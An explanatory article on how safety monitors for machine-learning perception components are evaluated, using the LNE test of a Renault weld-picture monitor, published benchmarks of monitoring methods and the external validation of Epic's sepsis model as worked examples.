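# Independent evaluation of safety monitors for machine-learning components in industry

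## What is a safety monitor for a machine-learning component?

A safety monitor is a mechanism that watches a machine-learning component while it runs and raises an alarm when the component's output may be unsafe to use. The component is software that has learned from examples to do a task such as finding people in camera pictures or judging whether a weld is sound. The French metrology laboratory LNE has evaluated a monitor for a weld-inspection component at the carmaker Renault. Researchers mostly use the term "runtime monitor", but *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, also lists older names such as "safety kernel" and "safety bag".

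A monitor can fail by missing an error in the component's output or by stopping a machine that was working well. Evaluating a monitor means finding out how often it does either. In an independent evaluation, someone other than the monitor's developer does this work.

### The parts and how they work together

For example, a driverless vehicle might carry pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. Its camera takes ten pictures a second. Each picture goes to the monitored component, a neural network with its surrounding software, which draws a box around every person it detects. The monitor may receive the picture, the network's internal values, the finished boxes, or readings from another sensor. Its only output is an alarm or no alarm.

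The last part is the controller, which turns the boxes and the alarm into an action. If there is no alarm, the vehicle drives on unless a box is in its path, in which case it brakes and waits for the person to pass. If the monitor raises an alarm, the controller stops the vehicle regardless of the boxes.

An alarm signals to the controller that the boxes may be wrong but does not show where the person is, so the monitor protects people only if the machine can do something safe without the component. A slow warehouse vehicle can nearly always stop. But Ferreira and colleagues point out that emergency braking may be dangerous for a car on a motorway, and that handing control to a human driver is hazardous when a fast reaction is needed. Other designs switch to a simpler controller or a backup sensor.

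For a mobile robot in an ordinary factory, the same survey describes a rule that needs no machine learning: compare the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects. The rule is easy to check, but a laser reading does not distinguish a person from a passing vehicle, so the robot has to treat both alike. The Fraunhofer IKS research institute in Germany wanted to tell them apart, which is a reason to use a camera and a neural network. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues describe a robot arm that should stop for people and keep working when an automated vehicle drives by.

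Some monitors are simple rules. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers this arrangement, in which a safety function without AI protects people from equipment that AI controls. Many monitors for camera systems, however, learn from data what normal operation looks like, so they are subject to some of the same uncertainty as the components they monitor.

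### Why industry uses monitors

Engineers write a conventional program to meet a specification, and a tester can check the program against it. For a learned component the specification is never complete. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from aviation, rail and car companies, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) try to define "pedestrian". The dictionary definition, a person going on foot, leaves out anyone in a wheelchair. Using "person" instead doesn't help, because the dictionary defines a person as a human, which still doesn't describe anything measurable in a picture. In practice the training pictures supply the missing detail and become part of the specification. If the warehouse pictures show only people who stand or walk, the specification doesn't cover a crouching worker.

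It is also impossible to prove such a component correct over its whole domain. A 640 by 480 pixel image already contains more than 300,000 values, so a test set can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Inspecting the network can't establish that it is correct either, because its workings are largely opaque. Neural networks can also give wrong outputs with high confidence, so their own confidence scores are a poor guide to whether an output is right.

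The Fraunhofer team tested a detector on 2,520 frames with 7,532 marked persons, and it missed 1,897 of them, about a quarter. The test set was deliberately hard, with people hidden behind the boxes they carried or fully covered by their clothing, so the figure does not describe an average working day. Kurzidem and colleagues calculate that combining nine consecutive frames would reduce the error to 0.2518 to the ninth power, roughly 4 in a million, below their target of 1 in 100,000. However, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour and the result is a probability per group of frames, so the two are not directly comparable. As the paper stresses, the calculation also holds only if errors in successive frames are independent. Often they are not, since a worker who crouches to tie a shoe stays down for far more than nine frames, and the detector may miss the worker in all of them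 for the same reason.

Repetition therefore helps against random errors but does little against systematic ones. Engineers usually respond by adding a second component of a different design, but as Delseny and colleagues observe, companies generally turn to machine learning where no other technique performs as well. A monitor has a less demanding task, because it only has to recognise when the component's answer should not be trusted, without finding the person itself.

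### What a monitor can detect

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by the kind of problem they detect. It starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the component is meant to work. For the warehouse vehicle, the ODD might specify indoor use, a range of lighting, people walking no faster than 1.6 metres a second and a vehicle speed of at most 2 metres a second.

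**ODD monitors** detect conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD). They usually apply fixed rules, often to readings from additional sensors. For example, if the vehicle rolls down a ramp at 2.5 metres a second, faster than the domain allows, a rule on the wheel-speed sensor raises the alarm. A monitor that examines pictures or looks for errors would not, because the picture is sharp and ordinary and the component correctly reports an empty aisle.

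**OOD monitors** detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the component's training data. Dario and colleagues built one that measures four properties of each picture, including brightness and the amount of edges, and raises an alarm if any value is at the extremes of what the training pictures contained. In the warehouse, a failing camera might produce grainy pictures while the light and the speed stay within their limits. The component then fails to detect a worker, but its internal values resemble those for a normal picture. The ODD monitor raises no alarm, and a monitor that relies on those internal values may not either. A monitor that measures the picture itself can detect the fault from the grain.

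**OMS monitors** detect out-of-model-scope inputs, which are inputs on which the monitored component gives a wrong output, whether or not they look unusual. They examine the network's internal layers or its output. For example, a component may fail to detect a worker crouching in an aisle, even though the light is good, the camera works and the training data included crouching workers. If the component drew a box around the worker a tenth of a second earlier, a consistency check can catch the error, because a person cannot vanish from the middle of an aisle in that time.

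*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the OMS idea exactly. If f(x) is the component's output on input x and Ω(x) is the true answer, the component's scope is the set of inputs for which f(x) = Ω(x). A perfect OMS monitor outputs 0 on every input in that set and 1 on every other input. Replacing the network with a newly trained one changes the scope, and so changes the perfect OMS monitor. The perfect OOD monitor would stay the same, because its definition refers to the training data, not f.

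In practice, researchers use these labels differently. Guérin and colleagues treat OOD and OMS as two ways of scoring a monitor, since the same technique can serve either purpose. Dario and colleagues also classify monitors by the signal they read, so they count as OMS monitors many detectors whose inventors called them OOD detectors. Anyone buying an "OOD detector" should ask which sense the supplier means.

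Dario and colleagues also tested one monitor of each kind, in series, on a network that locates runways for landing aircraft. The ODD and OOD checks came before the network and the OMS check after it. The network erred on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic pictures. Each monitor alone caught roughly a fifth of those errors, and the three together caught nearly half. The monitors therefore complemented one another, but their separate shares add up to 63%, so they overlapped more than the paper's account suggests. The combination also rejected many pictures that the network had handled correctly, amounting to 31% of the whole test set.

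A further test added artificial grain to the pictures. At the mildest level, the OMS monitor caught only about one in eight of the network's errors. The OOD monitor caught all of them, but it did so by rejecting almost every grainy picture, including those the network got right.

### The four outcomes, and precision and recall

Each picture either needs an alarm or does not, and the monitor either raises one or does not. That gives four outcomes:

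- a justified alarm, where the picture needed an alarm and received one;
- a false alarm, where there was nothing the monitor should have reported;
- a miss, where the monitor should have reported something and did not;
- a correct silence, where the picture needed no alarm and received none.

Engineers call these true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. These terms can be confusing because a person detector also has false negatives. If the detector misses a worker and the monitor raises an alarm, the detector has produced a false negative and the monitor a true positive.

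Suppose a tester runs 100 warehouse pictures through the system, and the component's output is wrong on 10 of them. The monitor raises 12 alarms, 6 on pictures with a wrong output and 6 on pictures with a right one. It therefore has 6 justified alarms, 6 false alarms, 4 misses and 84 correct silences.

Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, here 6 out of 12, or 50%. Recall is the share of cases needing an alarm that received one, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. With poor precision, the vehicle keeps stopping unnecessarily. Poor recall lets errors reach the controller, and in this warehouse an error may involve a person in the vehicle's path.

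Neither recall nor precision means much alone. A monitor that raised an alarm on all 100 pictures would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%, and the vehicle would never move. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The monitor in the example treats 90 of the 100 pictures correctly, but so would a monitor that never raised an alarm, because 90 of the pictures don't need one.

### What counts as a case needing an alarm

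All of these figures depend on how the tester decides, before the monitor runs, which pictures need an alarm. In the count above, a picture needs an alarm when the component's output is wrong. A second tester might instead require an alarm whenever dust, grain or glare has degraded the image. Suppose 15 of the same 100 pictures are degraded and all 12 alarms fell on them.

| | Alarm needed if the output is wrong | Alarm needed if the picture is degraded |
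|---|---|---|
| Cases needing an alarm | 10 | 15 |
| Justified alarms | 6 | 12 |
| False alarms | 6 | 0 |
| Misses | 4 | 3 |
| Correct silences | 84 | 85 |
| Precision | 50% | 100% |
| Recall | 60% | 80% |

Both columns describe the same monitor, pictures and alarms. The right-hand column looks much better, but it hides the worst cases. The monitor missed four errors, all on clear pictures, so the second tester records them as correct silences.

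Guérin and colleagues found the same effect in experiments with 27 data sets and two networks. They simulated a perfect OOD monitor, which rejects every foreign or altered picture and accepts every normal one, and measured its recall, the share of the network's errors that it would catch. Even when the foreign pictures showed kinds of object that the network had not been trained on and so could not classify correctly, median recall was below 93%, because the network also misclassified some normal pictures. Recall was lower still for altered pictures, and the monitor also raised false alarms because the network classified some of them correctly. One network classified 94% of the original pictures correctly and 80% after the researchers brightened them by a factor of two, so rejecting every brightened picture would discard four correct answers for each error it stopped.

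Guérin and colleagues conclude that testers should score monitors on the component's errors. This seems right for a monitor that guards one particular component, at least compared with scoring on image quality. But some errors do no harm, and overlooking a worker behind a fence is less dangerous than overlooking one in the aisle. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) simulated a car that must brake for a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars, and ran the scene 53 times with various image faults. When scored on the detector's errors, the monitor dealt with about three quarters of them with little downside. But it prevented half of the collisions, and it cut the car's running time by 80% because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. The paper proposes three measures that account for such consequences: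 safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

Even "wrong output" needs a definition. A detector's box rarely matches the true box exactly, so testers divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and call the detection correct if the result is above a threshold, commonly 0.5. Dario and colleagues required 0.7 for runways, and counted a picture as wrong if it had even one missing or extra box. With a threshold of 0.5, an alarm on a picture whose only fault was an overlap of 0.6 would have counted as false instead of justified.

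## What did an independent laboratory find when it tested a factory monitor?

The monitor that LNE tested for Renault checks photographs of welds for bad lighting and blur. It raised an alarm on at least 90% of the pictures that needed one, but between a fifth and a third of its alarms were false. The share of false alarms could be far higher on a working production line, because bad pictures are probably rarer there than in a test set. Kaakai and Raffi (2023) published the results and explained how the monitor works in a short workshop paper, *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*.

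### The plant and its weld classifier

The plant makes the parts that connect a car's body to its wheels, and the evaluation concerns the rear axle. Robots weld the axle's metal parts, and its mechanical quality depends on the welds. Several cameras photograph each weld from different angles. An operator looks at the photographs on a screen and classifies the weld as compliant, not compliant or unknown. Welds classified as unknown are given a closer technical examination.

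Almost every weld is good, and Kaakai and Raffi note that this is likely to dull the operator's attention. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection*, a later description of the same use case, covers about 114,000 pictures, of which 98.6% show sound welds and 1.4% defective ones. It does not name the plant, but at that rate an operator would look at about 70 pictures of sound welds for every picture of a defective one.

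Renault therefore developed a machine-learning model that makes a first assessment of each weld to assist the operator. This model, the monitored component, was trained on past pictures of compliant and non-compliant welds. It performs very well, but only under certain conditions. The monitor's developers studied those conditions with Renault's staff and concluded that brightness and blur affected the model's assessments most. The foundation attributes the blur to vibration of the production line.

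The developers ran the model on pictures with altered brightness and blur and recorded its F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number. The score dropped sharply outside certain ranges of brightness and blur, so the developers used those ranges as the monitor's limits.

The monitor applies fixed rules to the brightness and blur of each picture. The *Dataset Description* for a dataset from the same use case gives an example of such a rule, in which a picture counts as blurred if its sharpness score falls below 950. The monitor does not use the weld model's internal values. Kaakai and Raffi call pictures outside the monitor's limits "out-of-distribution", but in the classification of Dario and colleagues this is an ODD monitor.

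### Monitoring the present, the near past and the near future

The brightness and blur rules were meant to be part of a larger design. Kaakai and Raffi note that even good machine-learning models seldom exceed 99% accuracy. In their experience, a single wrong output rarely causes an accident, because engineers design safety-critical systems so that no single failure can cause one. Persistent failure is more dangerous because the longer a component gives wrong outputs, the more likely it is that another part of the system will fail during that time. The person detector described above, which misses a crouching worker in frame after frame, fails in this way.

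The paper therefore proposes three monitoring functions that work on different timescales and explains them with a simple example. A model has to reproduce a quantity that rises steadily over time, and its output must stay within a band that engineers have drawn around the true line.

- **Present-time monitoring** compares the latest output with the band. If the output jumps outside, this function detects it at once.
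- **Near-past monitoring** looks back over a window of adjustable length. If the output begins to oscillate, a single value reveals little, but several successive values show the pattern, which may be an early sign of failure.
- **Near-future monitoring** extends the current trend. If the output starts to climb so steeply that it will soon leave the band, this function can raise the alarm beforehand.

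A lamp on the weld line might dim over several days. A present-time monitor would check each picture separately and raise no alarm until one fell below the brightness limit. A near-past monitor could detect the steady decline, and a near-future monitor could estimate when the pictures would become too dark, giving the plant time to change the lamp.

Only the present-time function was ready for LNE to test. The other two were still in development, and Kaakai and Raffi said they would publish results for them, and for all three combined, in later papers. LNE's figures are therefore evidence about a set of brightness and blur rules, not about the paper's main proposal that combining timescales detects more anomalies.

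### How LNE ran the test

LNE is a public body under the French ministry responsible for industry. It joined the state-funded Confiance.ai programme in 2021, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2021*. More than 40 partners in the programme, including Renault, Airbus and Thales, developed methods and tools for trustworthy AI in industry. Twenty of the programme's first components and methods had been evaluated by the end of 2021.

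Kaakai and Raffi both worked at IRT SystemX, a research institute that was a founding member of the programme, and Kaakai also worked at Thales. Raffi had helped to develop the monitor. They describe LNE as an independent partner, and LNE calls itself an independent third party, but it belonged to the same programme as the developers, who also published the results. However, LNE selected the test pictures and decided how to score the monitor, so the developers could not choose easy pictures or a measure that favoured the monitor.

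The test set consisted of 11,000 randomly selected pictures. LNE distinguished four levels of degradation, which the paper calls "noise": none, slight, medium and strong. The monitor was supposed to raise an alarm only for pictures with medium or strong degradation.

The paper reports the results separately for four types of degradation:

| Type of degradation | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
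| Vertical motion blur | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Too dark | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Too light | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.85 |

The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the developers also used it for the weld model. The monitor was weakest on vertical motion blur, where it missed one in ten of the pictures it should have reported. The recall of 1.0 for light pictures may be rounded, so the monitor could have missed a few of them.

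Kaakai and Raffi call the recall good or very good, but say that the number of false alarms is still high and that a further version has to reduce it. The figures support both judgements but do not show why there were so many false alarms. One possible cause is that LNE and the developers used different thresholds for when a picture should raise an alarm. LNE set its threshold between slight and medium degradation, while the developers set theirs where the weld model's performance began to fall. If the monitor's limits were stricter than LNE's, it would have raised alarms on many slightly degraded pictures, as its developers intended, and LNE would have counted those alarms as false. Relaxing the limits would then remove many false alarms, but would probably also lower recall. A count of false alarms for each grade of degradation would show whether this was the cause, but the paper does not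 give one.

The paper also doesn't explain how the degraded pictures were made. LNE probably produced them artificially, because the categories resemble those in the programme's own software. Awadid and Robert's *On Assessing ML Model Robustness* describes tools from Confiance.ai that add vertical or horizontal motion blur to clean pictures to imitate camera vibration. With artificial blur, a tester can set the exact strength and know the right answer for each picture. But the tester would need real pictures to find out whether the monitor responds the same way to blur from a vibrating production line.

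### From the test set to the production line

The share of justified alarms in the plant could differ from the measured precision of 0.79, because precision depends on how common bad pictures are as well as on the monitor. Most alarms will be justified if bad pictures are common, but if they are rare, even a small rate of false alarms on good pictures can produce more false alarms than justified ones.

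A calculation for dark pictures shows the size of the effect. It needs three assumptions, since the paper gives neither the share of degraded pictures in the test set nor the share on the line:

- **Assumption A:** half of the test pictures needed an alarm. This would be the case if LNE used equal numbers of all four grades. It is also a common way to build such a test, and the *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* for a 2025 challenge on the same welds prescribes a balanced mix of normal and out-of-distribution pictures.
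- **Assumption B:** 1% of the pictures on the line are dark enough to need an alarm.
- **Assumption C:** the monitor has the same recall on the line as in the test, and raises false alarms on the same share of acceptable pictures.

The first four steps give the rate of false alarms in the test, and the last three apply it to the line.

1. Of 1,000 test pictures, 500 are too dark and 500 are acceptable (assumption A).
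2. With a recall of 0.99, the monitor raises 0.99 × 500 = 495 justified alarms.
3. With a precision of 0.79, these 495 are 79% of all alarms, so there are 495 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 627 alarms in total.
4. The remaining 132 alarms are false. They fall on 500 acceptable pictures, so the monitor raises an alarm on about 26% of acceptable pictures.
5. Of 10,000 pictures from the line, 100 are too dark and 9,900 are acceptable (assumption B). The monitor raises 99 justified alarms.
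6. It also raises false alarms on about 26.3% of the 9,900 acceptable pictures, which makes about 2,605 (assumption C).
7. In total there are 2,704 alarms, of which 99 are justified. That is about 3.7%, or fewer than 4 in 100.

The first part of the calculation can also be written as a formula. If P is the precision, R the recall and d the share of test pictures that needed an alarm, the monitor raises a false alarm on this share of the acceptable pictures:

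R × (1 − P) ÷ P × d ÷ (1 − d)

Under the same assumptions, the other three results lead to similar conclusions:

| Type of degradation | Acceptable pictures with a false alarm | Justified alarms if 1% of pictures on the line are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 42% | 2.1% |
| Horizontal motion blur | 45% | 2.1% |
| Too dark | 26% | 3.7% |
| Too light | 33% | 2.9% |

These estimates depend heavily on Assumption A. If only 10% of the test pictures needed an alarm, the dark-picture result would imply false alarms on about 3% of acceptable pictures, and about a quarter of the alarms on the line would be justified. A share above 79% is impossible, because the formula would then give false alarms on more than 100% of acceptable pictures. For shares between 10% and 79%, the published figures are consistent with anything from a fairly selective monitor to one that raises an alarm on nearly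 every picture. Publishing the share of degraded pictures in the test set would have let readers tell which kind of monitor it was.

Assumption C may be too pessimistic, because the acceptable test pictures included slightly degraded ones and the monitor may have raised most of its false alarms on those. Suppose that half of the acceptable test pictures were slightly dark and that all 132 false alarms fell on them. The monitor would then raise an alarm on 53% of slightly dark pictures and on no clean ones. If 10% of the pictures on the line were slightly dark and 1% too dark, there would be 526 false alarms and 99 justified ones per 10,000 pictures. About 16% of alarms would then be justified, four times the earlier figure.

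The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. In the foundation's description of the use case, the operator receives pictures that fall outside the stated conditions, that the model judges defective, or that it cannot classify. With false alarms on 26% of acceptable pictures, the check for darkness would send 27% of all pictures to an operator who until now has inspected every weld. The plant could still save a large share of its inspections, even though very few of the alarms would be justified. The saving would shrink with each further check, since the blur rules also raise false alarms. It may also be smaller because each weld has several photographs, and an alarm on one may be enough to require an inspection. The paper has no figures for all the rules working together.

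The same monitor would be useless on a machine that has to stop at every alarm. The warehouse vehicle described earlier takes ten pictures a second, so if 26% of them set off a false alarm, it would get two or three false alarms every second.

### What the test left open

LNE compared the alarms with picture quality but did not check whether the weld model had given a wrong verdict on the pictures that triggered an alarm. A recall of 0.99 therefore means that 99 of 100 overly dark pictures triggered an alarm. Kaakai and Raffi explain the importance of recall by the danger of missing a non-compliant weld, which could mislead readers into thinking that the system stopped 99 of 100 defective welds.

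The two could differ widely because a monitor of picture quality raises no alarm when the model misjudges a clear picture, as in the warehouse count above. The developers' experiments with altered pictures show that the model performs worse outside the limits, so the alarms probably have some value, but it is unknown how many wrong verdicts they would catch.

*Trimming the Risk* (2024), a study of another industrial inspection system, judged filters for incoming pictures by how well they removed those on which the model's output was unreliable. The people who proposed the filters ran the test themselves, so it was not independent, but its measure is closer to what a plant's operators need to know. LNE could have used this measure if it had run the weld model on the 11,000 pictures and had reliable labels for the welds. But at the 1.4% defect rate in the foundation's data, 11,000 random pictures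 would contain only about 154 defective welds, and the model would probably have misjudged only some of these.

The test ended with the alarm and did not measure how operators respond to it. Renault wanted an assistant partly because people who see almost nothing but good welds become less attentive. Operators may become less attentive again if 96% of the alarms they receive are for acceptable pictures. They might start to dismiss alarms, or trust the model too much when there is no alarm. Measuring either effect would require a trial with operators at work.

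The paper gives no confidence limits and does not state how many pictures it used for each type of degradation. If the 11,000 pictures were divided equally among the four types, and half of each group needed an alarm, each recall would rest on 1,375 pictures, and a recall of 0.99 would mean about 14 misses. A different division would make some figures much less certain than others. The figures are also uncertain because the paper does not define where slight degradation ends and medium begins, and a small shift in that boundary would change every figure in the results.

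This problem extends beyond the Renault test. In *IA en métrologie et métrologie pour l'IA*, Delaborde, who heads AI evaluation at LNE, observes that many people regard the methods for evaluating AI as empirical and subjective, with uncontrolled uncertainties that add up. Delaborde calls for reference methods and agreed performance criteria, which metrologists already have for measuring length and mass.

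The monitor checks only brightness and blur, but the foundation's description also limits the position of the part, which may shift by up to 5 millimetres, and the angle of the weld seam, which may turn by up to 10 degrees either way. A crooked part in a sharp, well-lit picture would break these conditions without triggering an alarm. A cable hiding half the weld would also go undetected unless it changed the brightness or blur enough. The data cover 12 types of weld seam, some more critical to safety than others, but the paper does not break down its results by seam.

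### What followed at Renault

A year after the paper appeared, IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) reported that Renault had already shown automatic weld inspection was feasible, but that its quality managers were reluctant to use the system at stations where an operator checked the welds, especially the critical ones. The programme's partners then used their tools to evaluate the system's robustness, explanations and monitoring functions, which is described in the announcement as the first end-to-end evaluation of the programme's method. The announcement includes no precision or recall figures, and no information on whether the managers changed their minds.

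Some of the missing detail may never become public. Awadid and Robert report that the programme also tried its robustness methods on weld inspection, but that they cannot share detailed results because the industrial use cases are confidential. Renault has an understandable interest in keeping its defect rates private, but this confidentiality makes the monitor's published figures hard for outsiders to check, even though a national laboratory produced them.

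The 2025 challenge made Renault's weld pictures available to anyone who wanted to build a better inspection component, and entries were scored partly on how well they recognised unsuitable pictures. It was not a second outside evaluation of the original monitor, because competitors submitted their own components and the organiser was not an outsider. IRT SystemX's *Terms & Conditions* name the institute as the organiser, and Raffi had helped to develop the monitor there.

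## Why should the developer not be the only evaluator?

Kaakai and Raffi could have published a test of the weld monitor without involving LNE. The developers had the pictures and the weld model, and they probably knew the production line better than any laboratory. There are four arguments against relying on such a test alone. Developers may test only for the failures they anticipated when building the monitor, and they may report results on the same pictures they used to tune it. They can also choose the measure, and they lose money if the result is bad. The evidence is better for some of these arguments than for others, and a company could address part of the problem without hiring an outside evaluator.

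### Testing for familiar failures

The developers of a monitor decide which failures it should detect. If they also design the test, they will probably work from the same list, so a failure they overlooked will be missing from both the monitor and the test. Suppose the developers of the warehouse monitor think of darkness and grainy pictures, but not of a wet floor that reflects people. The monitor does well when they test it on dark and grainy pictures, so they have no reason to suspect a problem with wet floors.

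An outside evaluation can still be limited by the developer's choice of test conditions. LNE tested the Renault monitor for blur and bad lighting, the conditions its developers had chosen. A laboratory that chose its own conditions might also have tested for parts in the wrong position.

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) recommends that the people who verify a system be separate from those who specify and build it, and that the verifiers write their own requirements for test data and collect the data themselves. The report also suggests that several teams write requirements independently, because close agreement between them is a sign that the requirements are sound. But no team can be sure that its requirements are complete. A test of how well a monitor detects new kinds of object assumes that the test examples resemble those the monitor will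 meet later, and the report notes that nobody can check this assumption before the system is in use.

### An outside benchmark of three monitors

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested three monitors that other research groups had devised:

- **ALOOC**, which Sabokrou and colleagues proposed in 2018, learns to reconstruct pictures of each kind of object the network knows. If it reconstructs a new picture badly, it raises an alarm.
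- **Outside-the-box**, which Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling proposed in 2020, records the range of the network's internal values on the training pictures and raises an alarm when a new picture falls outside it.
- **ODIN**, which Liang, Li and Srikant proposed in 2018, adjusts the network's confidence scores so that unusual pictures stand out, and raises an alarm if the confidence is too low.

Each group had compared its monitor with other methods and reported the best results for its own. However, all three had tested only for novelty, meaning pictures of objects the network had not learned to recognise. The ALOOC and outside-the-box groups had created this novelty by leaving one or two kinds of object out of the training data.

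Ferreira and colleagues built 79 test sets from two collections of traffic signs and one of everyday objects. Besides novelty, they included noise, severe sensor faults, changes such as snow and fog, and adversarial pictures, which contain small alterations intended to mislead the network. They scored the monitors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for one that does no better than guessing and −1 for one that is always wrong. These are some of the results:

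| Test pictures | ALOOC | Outside-the-box | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| German signs, with Belgian signs as novelty | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| German signs, with everyday objects as novelty | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Everyday objects, with German signs as novelty | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Everyday objects, adversarial | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| Everyday objects in dense fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| German signs in dense fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
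| German signs in heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. That fits most of the results, but ALOOC did very well on German signs in heavy snow and worse than guessing on the same signs in fog. A good result for one kind of fault is therefore weak evidence of how a monitor will handle another, which supports testing for more faults than the developer lists. In a 2024 survey, Ferreira and colleagues similarly advise testers to cover every threat that the safety analysis has identified.

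Narrow testing can't be the whole explanation, because the monitors also did badly on novelty, the one problem their inventors had tested. Ferreira and colleagues had expected telling traffic signs from everyday objects to be easier than detecting a kind of object left out of the same collection. Yet no monitor scored above 0.23 on any novelty test.

The monitors also lowered the score on normal pictures of German signs. The network alone scored 0.96, but when alarms were allowed to cancel its answers, the score fell to between 0.50 and 0.64, depending on the monitor, because so many alarms were false.

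The benchmark has two important limits. The network was very small, with about 100,000 parameters, and Ferreira and colleagues had to choose some alarm thresholds themselves because the original papers did not give them. For ODIN, they used the lowest confidence score on the training pictures. They acknowledge that other criteria would have produced different results, so the inventors might have achieved better scores with the same monitors.

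Later work on other monitors has not been much more encouraging. In the runway test by Dario and colleagues, the three monitors together caught nearly half of the network's errors but rejected about 39% of its correct answers (31 ÷ 80). Rejecting 39% of all pictures at random would have caught about 39% of the errors, so the three monitors did only somewhat better than chance.

### Tuning and testing on the same pictures

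Developers usually try many settings and choose one based on its score. If they report that score, it will tend to be too high, even if they acted honestly.

Suppose a developer tries 20 settings of a monitor, each of which would catch 80% of bad pictures in the long run. The developer runs all 20 on the same 100 bad pictures and keeps the setting with the highest recall.

1. Each setting catches 80 of the 100 pictures on average, but the number varies by chance. Its standard deviation is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4.
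2. The probability that a particular setting catches at least 85 is about 13%.
3. The probability that none of the 20 does so is about 0.87 to the twentieth power, or 6%. The best setting therefore catches at least 85 pictures in 94% of such trials.
4. On average, the best setting catches about 87 pictures, so the developer reports a recall of 87%.
5. On 100 new bad pictures, the same setting catches 80 on average.

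The developer has gained seven percentage points by luck. The calculation assumes that the 20 settings succeed or fail independently. In practice, similar thresholds catch mostly the same pictures, which makes the gain smaller. The gain also shrinks as the test includes more bad pictures. With 10,000, the best setting would score only about 80.7%. The problem is therefore worst where bad cases are scarce, as with Renault's defective welds.

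Developers can also tune a monitor to the kind of fault they will later test it on. ODIN's inventors used out-of-distribution pictures to calibrate it. Ferreira and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because a user doesn't know in advance what unusual pictures will arrive. They tuned all three monitors on normal pictures only, and say this made the task harder and drastically reduced performance.

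The remedy is to set some pictures aside until the settings are final. This requires discipline more than independence. Even an outside laboratory can lose the benefit if it tests a monitor, lets the developer adjust it and then tests the new version on the same pictures, since the developer would be using the reported scores to tune the monitor to the test. To test an improved version of the weld monitor fairly, LNE would need new pictures.

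### Choosing what counts as success

A developer can also make a weak monitor look good by choosing which figures to publish. When Ferreira and colleagues mixed German traffic signs with everyday objects, the outside-the-box monitor raised an alarm on 79% of the normal pictures, and its correlation score was only 0.15. Yet it had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.91, which look at least as good as LNE's results for vertical blur on the weld line. The figures imply that about 80% of the test pictures were novel, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every picture would have had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1.

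The definition of a correct alarm leaves even more room for choice. One well-documented example is the sepsis warning model that Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical-records software, offers to hospitals. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and the hospital can set the score above which staff receive an alert.

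Epic developed and validated the first version of its sepsis prediction model itself. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

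*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found that the model had an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

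In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers attributed the gap to differences in how the two sides defined and timed sepsis, but did not call Epic's analysis wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had defined its onset as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. The difference in timing matters to hospitals because an alert about a patient whom doctors are already treating is of little use.

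In a statement published in the Healthcare IT News article *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and be more suitable for doctors and nurses. That is true, but a higher threshold would also make the model miss more than 67% of cases, and it would not change the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

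### How large is the gap elsewhere, and what has changed?

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined the outside studies of Epic's tools and compared them with the company's own figures:

| What the tool predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
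| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |

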